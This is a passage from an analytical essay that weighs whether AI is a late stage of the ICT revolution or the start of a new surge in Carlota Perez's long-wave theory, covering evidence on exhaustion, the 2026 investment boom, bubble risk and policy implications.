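Perez also requires that the old revolution be exhausted before a new one begins. Schwartz and Robinson argue that ICT has reached this point. Smartphone sales peaked in 2018. The cost per transistor fell steadily until 2014 but no longer does, and by 2023 a new chip factory cost about $18 billion. In the year to June 2024, Apple, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft announced plans to buy back $191 billion of their own shares, which Schwartz and Robinson take as a sign that the companies lacked better uses for the money.

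The smartphone figures are weak evidence, because one technology system can mature while the revolution around it continues. The chip figures are stronger evidence, because microchips are the low-cost input of the whole ICT revolution. The companies that bought back shares have found new uses for their money. According to Burnett, the largest cloud companies plan to invest more than $700 billion in 2026.

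Most of that investment is for AI, so both sides must decide whether AI belongs to ICT before they can judge whether the ICT revolution has ended. If AI is part of ICT, then ICT is clearly not exhausted, because its newest products are growing very quickly, but the rest of ICT looks mature if AI is separate.

American productivity statistics do not settle the question either. *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, notes that output per hour grew by 2.3 percent a year from 1947 to 2007 but has grown by only 1.6 percent a year since. It says that long-wave theory is perhaps the best explanation, because older technologies are exhausted and AI could be the source of the next wave. Perez would also expect slow growth, but she believes that ICT is stuck in its turning point and has yet to spread its benefits.

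Li also infers that the AI cycle is young from how the stock-market value of the American AI industry is divided. Makers of chips, memory and equipment account for 47 percent, and cloud and network companies for 50 percent. Platforms and applications account for only 3 percent, compared with 60 percent in the internet industry. This suggests that AI is at an early stage, but a new technology system within an old revolution would look much the same, as television did in its first years. Li calls AI the "fourth" technological revolution, so he is not using Perez's count, and he does not explain why AI should start a new cycle instead of extending the last one.

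Burnett uses Perez's framework, but his dates fit it poorly. He writes that the financial frenzy in each earlier surge peaked about 25 to 30 years after the big bang, which would put the next peak between 2045 and 2052. Yet he already sees some signs of a "mid-to-late frenzy" in share prices. Either the sixth surge is moving several times faster than any before it, or these prices are not signs of a new surge.

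### A forerunner of the sixth revolution

Perez also imagines that the next revolution could combine AI with biotechnology and "a whole constellation of new materials". AI would then be both part of the fifth revolution (ICT) and a forerunner of the sixth, as steel was of the third.

Her list is close to that of Schwartz and Robinson, who add renewable energy. They are less certain about timing than the title of their essay might suggest, and they describe three scenarios. In one, AI leads a new wave. In another, which they credit to Perez but doubt, the ICT wave continues. In the third, shortages, political conflict and opposition from established firms delay the new wave through a difficult decade.

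Much of this disagreement is about dates. Perez starts the third revolution when steel became cheap, not when it first came into use, and she could date a sixth in the same way. AI is already getting cheaper, but some of the technologies likely to accompany it are still expensive. Schwartz and Robinson acknowledge that the new biological fibres still cost more than the ones they would replace. If such materials and new medicines become cheap in the 2030s, Perez could date the sixth revolution from then and call today's AI its forerunner. Schwartz and Robinson could date it from the 2020s while agreeing with her about nearly everything that had happened.

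They would still disagree about whether ICT has a golden age ahead of it, which matters for policy now. Perez and Burnett also disagree about more than dates, because Burnett thinks AI and cheap intelligence have started a new surge without biotechnology or new materials.

The idea of a forerunner makes Perez's position more plausible but harder to refute. She can call AI a stage of ICT if it mainly changes the digital economy, or a forerunner if it becomes central to a later revolution. The clearest evidence against her would be an AI-led surge that began in the early 2020s and went through its own crash and deployment period, while the ICT golden age never came. Given how long she says surges last, that evidence would take decades to appear.

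## What the classification implies for the AI boom and for policy

If AI belongs to the ICT revolution, the present investment boom comes at an odd time. In Perez's theory, bubbles occur in the installation period, but ICT is 55 years old and has already had two crashes, in internet shares in 2000 and in housing and banking in 2008. By her usual timetable, it should be well into the deployment period. Yet Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta expect to spend more than $720 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, nearly three times the level of two years ago (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*).

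Perez's explanation is that the ICT revolution has stalled halfway.

### Why the ICT golden age is late

Perez did not always expect a delay. In 2005 she told the magazine strategy+business that "finance capital has done its job" and that the next task was to spread the new paradigm through all the world's economies. She changed her dating after the 2008 crisis, and by 2019 she treated both crashes as part of one long turning point. In a tweet quoted in Ben Thompson's technology newsletter, Stratechery, she wrote, "I see the present as the 1930s." Thompson also reports that she suggested Covid might end the turning point, as the Second World War had ended the previous one in the United States.

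Covid did not end ICT's installation period, and in June 2022 Perez published a blog post, *A long delayed golden age*, to explain why it had lasted so long. She gave six reasons, and in *Articles and Blogs*, a list on her website, she attributes three to the nature of the revolution and three to its context. The newsletter Just Two Things lists them in *29 June 2022. Innovation* (2022). The first three are that ICT changes mental rather than manual work, that it is spreading across the whole world, and that its infrastructure arrived late. The other three are the power of global finance, the rise of China, and ageing leaders. Perez considers China and finance the most important.

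Perez argues that investors now make money from rising asset prices without funding much production. Digital Economy Dispatch's *Why is Digital Transformation Taking So Long?* (2022) quotes her term for the result, "differential inflation", in which asset owners grow richer and people who live on salaries grow poorer. Governments gave public money to the banks after the crash, while private investors put money into cryptocurrencies, space travel and virtual worlds. She told Lebdioui in 2025 that governments had responded to both crashes with "free money to continue the casino" instead of punishing those responsible. She also thinks governments were weaker than in the 1930s because they had given up much of their power to regulate in the Reagan and Thatcher years. Incomes continued to diverge, and both the installation period and the turning point became the longest on record.

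The late infrastructure is the easiest of the six reasons to check. Just Two Things puts the first commercial use of the web 23 years after the microprocessor. This delay helps explain why the first bubble burst 29 years into the surge, whereas the crash of 1929 came 21 years into an earlier one. It does not explain why the golden age has still not come 26 years after the bubble burst. Perez relies on finance, China and politics to explain that, but an analyst who looked for special circumstances could probably find as many for any surge that ran late.

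Perez's descriptions of the present phase have broadly agreed since 2022, though she uses her own terms loosely. In the blog post she writes that ICT seems "stuck in the installation period" or in the turning point. In the 2024 essay she places it "in the middle of its diffusion process" and at "the threshold of a golden age", but she also mentions its "maturity", a word that normally describes the end of a surge in her theory. In the 2025 interview she speaks of "this long installation period" and also says that the world is now in the turning point. All of these put ICT after two crashes and before a golden age, but it is unclear whether installation has ended. A bubble in AI is normal if it has not, but a huge new bubble is much harder to fit into her sequence if the turning point began in 2000 or 2008.

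Perez has also long thought the golden age was close. According to a summary in *Interviews and Podcasts* on her website, she told a conference in Milan in 2011 that the world was in the middle period before the internet's production boom. In 2021 she co-wrote a chapter called "The Golden Age at our Doorsteps". She presents the golden age as a possibility that depends on governments, so its absence does not refute a forecast. But her theory sets no maximum length for a turning point, so however long ICT goes without a golden age, she can hold that one still lies ahead and that AI belongs to it.

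### What Perez expects from an AI crash

In August 2025 Perez told John Thornhill of the Financial Times, "I have not seen a golden age happening without a crash." She added that if the AI bubble burst, it could lead to bigger upheavals and "gigantic instability", because capital markets favoured speculative games such as crypto over productive investment and because global debt was more than three times world GDP.

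The column's sentence "As for AI, we remain in that manic installation phase" is Thornhill's wording, not Perez's. It gives AI an installation period of its own, which fits badly with her view that AI is part of an older revolution. Thornhill also reports her argument that finance, corporate power, populism and climate change have brought the world to a turning point, and *In the press*, on her website, summarises the column in the same way.

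In Perez's account, ICT needs a third crash because the rescues of 2000 and 2008 kept the first two from frightening governments and business into reform. A crash is necessary for a golden age, in her view, but not sufficient unless it leads to such reform. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology writer who met Perez when she lectured at IBM in 2005, has asked her from time to time when deployment would begin, and she has consistently answered that the necessary financial corrections have still not taken place.

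Perez told Lebdioui that capitalism makes significant changes only in a major crisis. Her example is Covid, when companies that had preached free markets asked the state for help and governments paid people's wages. An AI crash is therefore one possible trigger, and she also mentions political chaos, climate disasters and a debt crisis. None of them guarantees a good result. The slump of the 1930s helped bring Roosevelt to power in the United States and Hitler to power in Germany. Defenders of the 2008 bank rescues could add that letting the banks fail might have caused a second Great Depression, with no assurance of a New Deal afterwards.

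Financial historians disagree about how far the damage would spread. Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, reports that, according to William Quinn, a bursting bubble has limited effects when banks have stayed out of it, as they did in the British railway mania of the 1840s. Andrew Odlyzko, who has studied the railway manias, told Harford that investors who persevered after the 1830s mania did well in the end, but those who persevered after the manias of the 1840s and 1860s did not. He distrusts the comparison with AI because people at least understood how railways worked and what they were for.

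### Whether deployment has already happened

Thompson offered a simpler solution to the puzzle in 2021, arguing that ICT had probably already had its deployment period, in the two decades after the dot-com crash. More than four billion people were using the internet. Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Facebook had given investors some of the best returns of the period, and Wladawsky-Berger (2022) quotes him as saying they did so by "reinvesting their own profits", as production capital does in Perez's theory. Thompson also saw signs of maturity. New products reached saturation very quickly, large companies spent much of their time with legislators and courts, and profits accumulated with no obvious place to invest them.

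If Thompson is right, the golden age was disappointing, but he thinks the theory allows for that. Perez wrote in 2002 that the German war economy after 1933 could count as a kind of "synergy phase", her name for the first part of deployment. Thompson sees a darker synergy between governments and technology companies in Chinese censorship and American mass surveillance.

Just Two Things makes a similar case from economic history. By its dating, the first surge's deployment ran from 1797 to 1829, when Britain saw wage suppression and unrest, and the Great Reform Act came only in 1832. The Liberal welfare reforms began only in 1906, after years of extreme inequality and two years before the deployment of steel and electricity ended. On this view, ICT has produced plenty of wealth that has not been shared, and a fairer settlement may come late or not at all.

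This is a serious challenge because it separates the spread of a technology from the fair distribution of its gains, which Perez tends to treat as one. Her own account of the Victorian boom, which mostly benefited the middle classes, shows that a technology can spread without its gains being shared fairly. But deployment should also raise productivity in every sector, and American productivity has grown slowly since 2007, which fits a stalled revolution better than a completed one. Wladawsky-Berger, who knows both arguments well, left the question open in 2022.

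Whether a sixth revolution is due depends on when deployment of the ICT revolution began. If it began soon after 2000 and lasted the usual two or three decades, it would end between the early 2020s and the early 2030s. Investors would then be looking for something radically new at about the time AI became useful. Just Two Things expected a new surge in the late 2020s, but it named biology and new materials as the best candidates. Thompson's candidate was crypto. Both were writing before ChatGPT, and neither chose AI. The rival reading is therefore consistent with a new revolution but doesn't show that AI is that revolution.

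If AI is nevertheless the new revolution, Burnett's dates again pose a timing problem, and Perez's critics have to explain why the bubble came decades early. Perez's own classification has a timing problem too, because a bubble in the information and communication technology revolution would be decades late.

### The boom at the end of 2026

In November 2025 Thompson was sure that AI was in a bubble. His Stratechery article *The Benefits of Bubbles* compares OpenAI's $1.4 trillion in infrastructure deals with its reported revenue of $13 billion. He expected the bubble to burst but, following Perez, thought it might leave something useful behind. After 2000, for example, telecom companies went bankrupt, but the cheap fibre-optic cable they had laid carried internet traffic for the next two decades.

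Thompson points out a weakness in the comparison. Much of the money for AI goes on chips, which most of the large cloud companies write off over about five years, whereas a railway or a cable lasts for decades. He is more hopeful about chip factories and power plants. Cheap electricity from bankrupt power projects would be valuable even if demand for AI collapsed.

Thompson also draws on the book *Boom*, in which Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber argue that a bubble coordinates investment. When one group builds for a particular future, it lowers the risk for others building parts of the same future. In the 1990s, for example, internet providers, search engines and online shops created customers for one another. Perez makes almost the same argument for government policy, which she thinks should give many firms a common direction. Hobart and Huber's account suggests that excited investors can sometimes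 do this without the state, though they choose the direction for its expected profit rather than its benefit to society.

By March 2026 Thompson had changed his mind. In Stratechery's *Agents Over Bubbles* (2026), he argues that AI agents create real demand for computing. An agent calls a model many times during a task and checks its own results, so a person using agents can consume far more computing power than someone using a chatbot. He thinks businesses will pay for this because it raises the output of workers they already pay. He concedes that his declaring the bubble over might be a sign of a bubble.

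Spending has continued to rise. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that the four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier.

*What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether the AI boom will end badly. Gildea studied nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and found about 200 booms that required large-scale construction. Three in four ended in a bust, with share prices falling by a median of 58 percent within three years of their peak. AI shares two features with the busts. Investors can buy shares in companies that do nothing but AI, and outside money, much of it debt, pays for the construction. The debt weakens the reassurance that Quinn took from the 1840s, though how much depends on whether banks hold it.

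Demand is the main difference. Before past busts, companies built ahead of paying customers, but Warren and Gildea estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143 percent of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. However, revenue must grow by 64 percent a year, to about 2.7 times its current level, to cover the data centres that companies have committed to for the next two years. AI developers may also be paying part of today's revenue with money raised from investors, so that revenue is weaker evidence of lasting demand than sales to ordinary businesses would be.

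These figures help a good deal in judging the risk to investors but very little in placing AI in Perez's scheme. Gildea's busts include British bicycle makers in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s, and nobody counts either as a technological revolution. If there have been some 200 such booms and only five revolutions, AI could boom and crash whether it is a new surge, a late stage of the old one, or neither.

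The boom's funding gives some support to Perez's view that AI continues the ICT revolution. In her theory, outside investors finance a new revolution, but the biggest spenders on AI are established ICT companies. The evidence is mixed, though, because OpenAI is a young company and the boom's outside debt looks like the finance of a revolution's early "installation period".

### What governments should do

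Perez writes in the 2024 essay that her question "is not as pedantic as it may seem", because the answer affects public policy. In the early decades of a revolution, the state "gets out of the way" and lets financial markets support people experimenting with the unknown. Many experiments fail, and nobody can tell in advance which will succeed. Once the potential of the technologies is clear and social stability is at risk, governments need new institutions and rules to direct them. A government therefore has a reason to wait if it believes AI has started a sixth revolution, but a reason to act now if it accepts Perez's view that AI is part of the ICT revolution, which has had half a century of experiments.

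In her research on earlier golden ages, Perez identifies three areas in which the leading states made major changes. They chose a direction for investment and secured the tax revenue and competent officials to pursue it. They restrained the powerful by regulating monopolies and reconnecting finance with production. They also reversed the growth of inequality through welfare, education, health and infrastructure.

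She regards finance as the most urgent of these today. In *It's time for a smart, green, fair and global golden age* (Perez, 2022), she calls the financial world "a giant global casino", and in the 2024 essay she calls reconnecting it with the real economy "the real goal". She doubts that AI will make growth fairer or greener without that reconnection. But she doesn't name a specific tax or rule that would achieve it in either the essay or the 2025 interview, which is a large gap in a programme that depends so heavily on finance. She is clearer about the precedents for controlling monopolies and supporting workers. Earlier governments created antitrust agencies and welfare states, and in 2019 interviews she discussed a new welfare state and a universal basic income, which she connects with both innovation and fairness.

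Her preferred direction is green growth, which she has worked out in the most detail. She proposes that manufacturers rent out home appliances instead of selling short-lived ones. They would compete to make machines that last for decades, local workers would maintain them with 3D-printed parts, and households could have a refrigerator without buying one on credit. She also proposes moving the production of consumer goods to poorer countries, which would then buy equipment, infrastructure and advanced services from richer ones. Perez thinks an ICT golden age needs this new demand, as mass production needed suburbs. She criticises the green movement for starting with electric cars rather than home insulation, which would have saved energy and created jobs without asking poorer people to give up a car that may be their only asset.

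Perez believes that ICT suits this direction because it is intangible and can turn products into services, as it has done with music and film. AI complicates that claim because its data centres need vast amounts of electricity and equipment. She classifies AI as part of ICT, so by her own account the AI boom is making ICT more material. She accepts that digital technologies must become sustainable too, but the boom shows that they will not do so automatically.

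The two readings differ less in their policy implications than the 2024 essay suggests. In that essay Perez describes what states have usually done at the start of a revolution, but her advice in the 2025 interview, to protect the people who lose out as well as support experiments, applies from the start. By this standard, workers whose jobs AI eliminates need support now, whether AI is four years into a sixth revolution or a late stage of the fifth.

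Other measures don't depend on the classification either. Climate change is a reason for green policy at any point in a surge. If a government finds that an AI product is causing serious harm, it has no reason to delay regulation for twenty years until the middle of a revolution.

The remaining dispute is mainly over how much freedom to give finance and how firmly to steer investment. Perez told Lebdioui that "relatively unfettered finance is indispensable" for exploring a new revolution. If AI is one, tight control of finance could block experiments that nobody has yet thought of, and an early choice of direction might prove wrong. If AI is part of the ICT revolution, leaving finance alone would prolong a turning point that has already lasted too long. Tilting the playing field reduces the risk of blocking experiments, because it still lets firms decide what to try.
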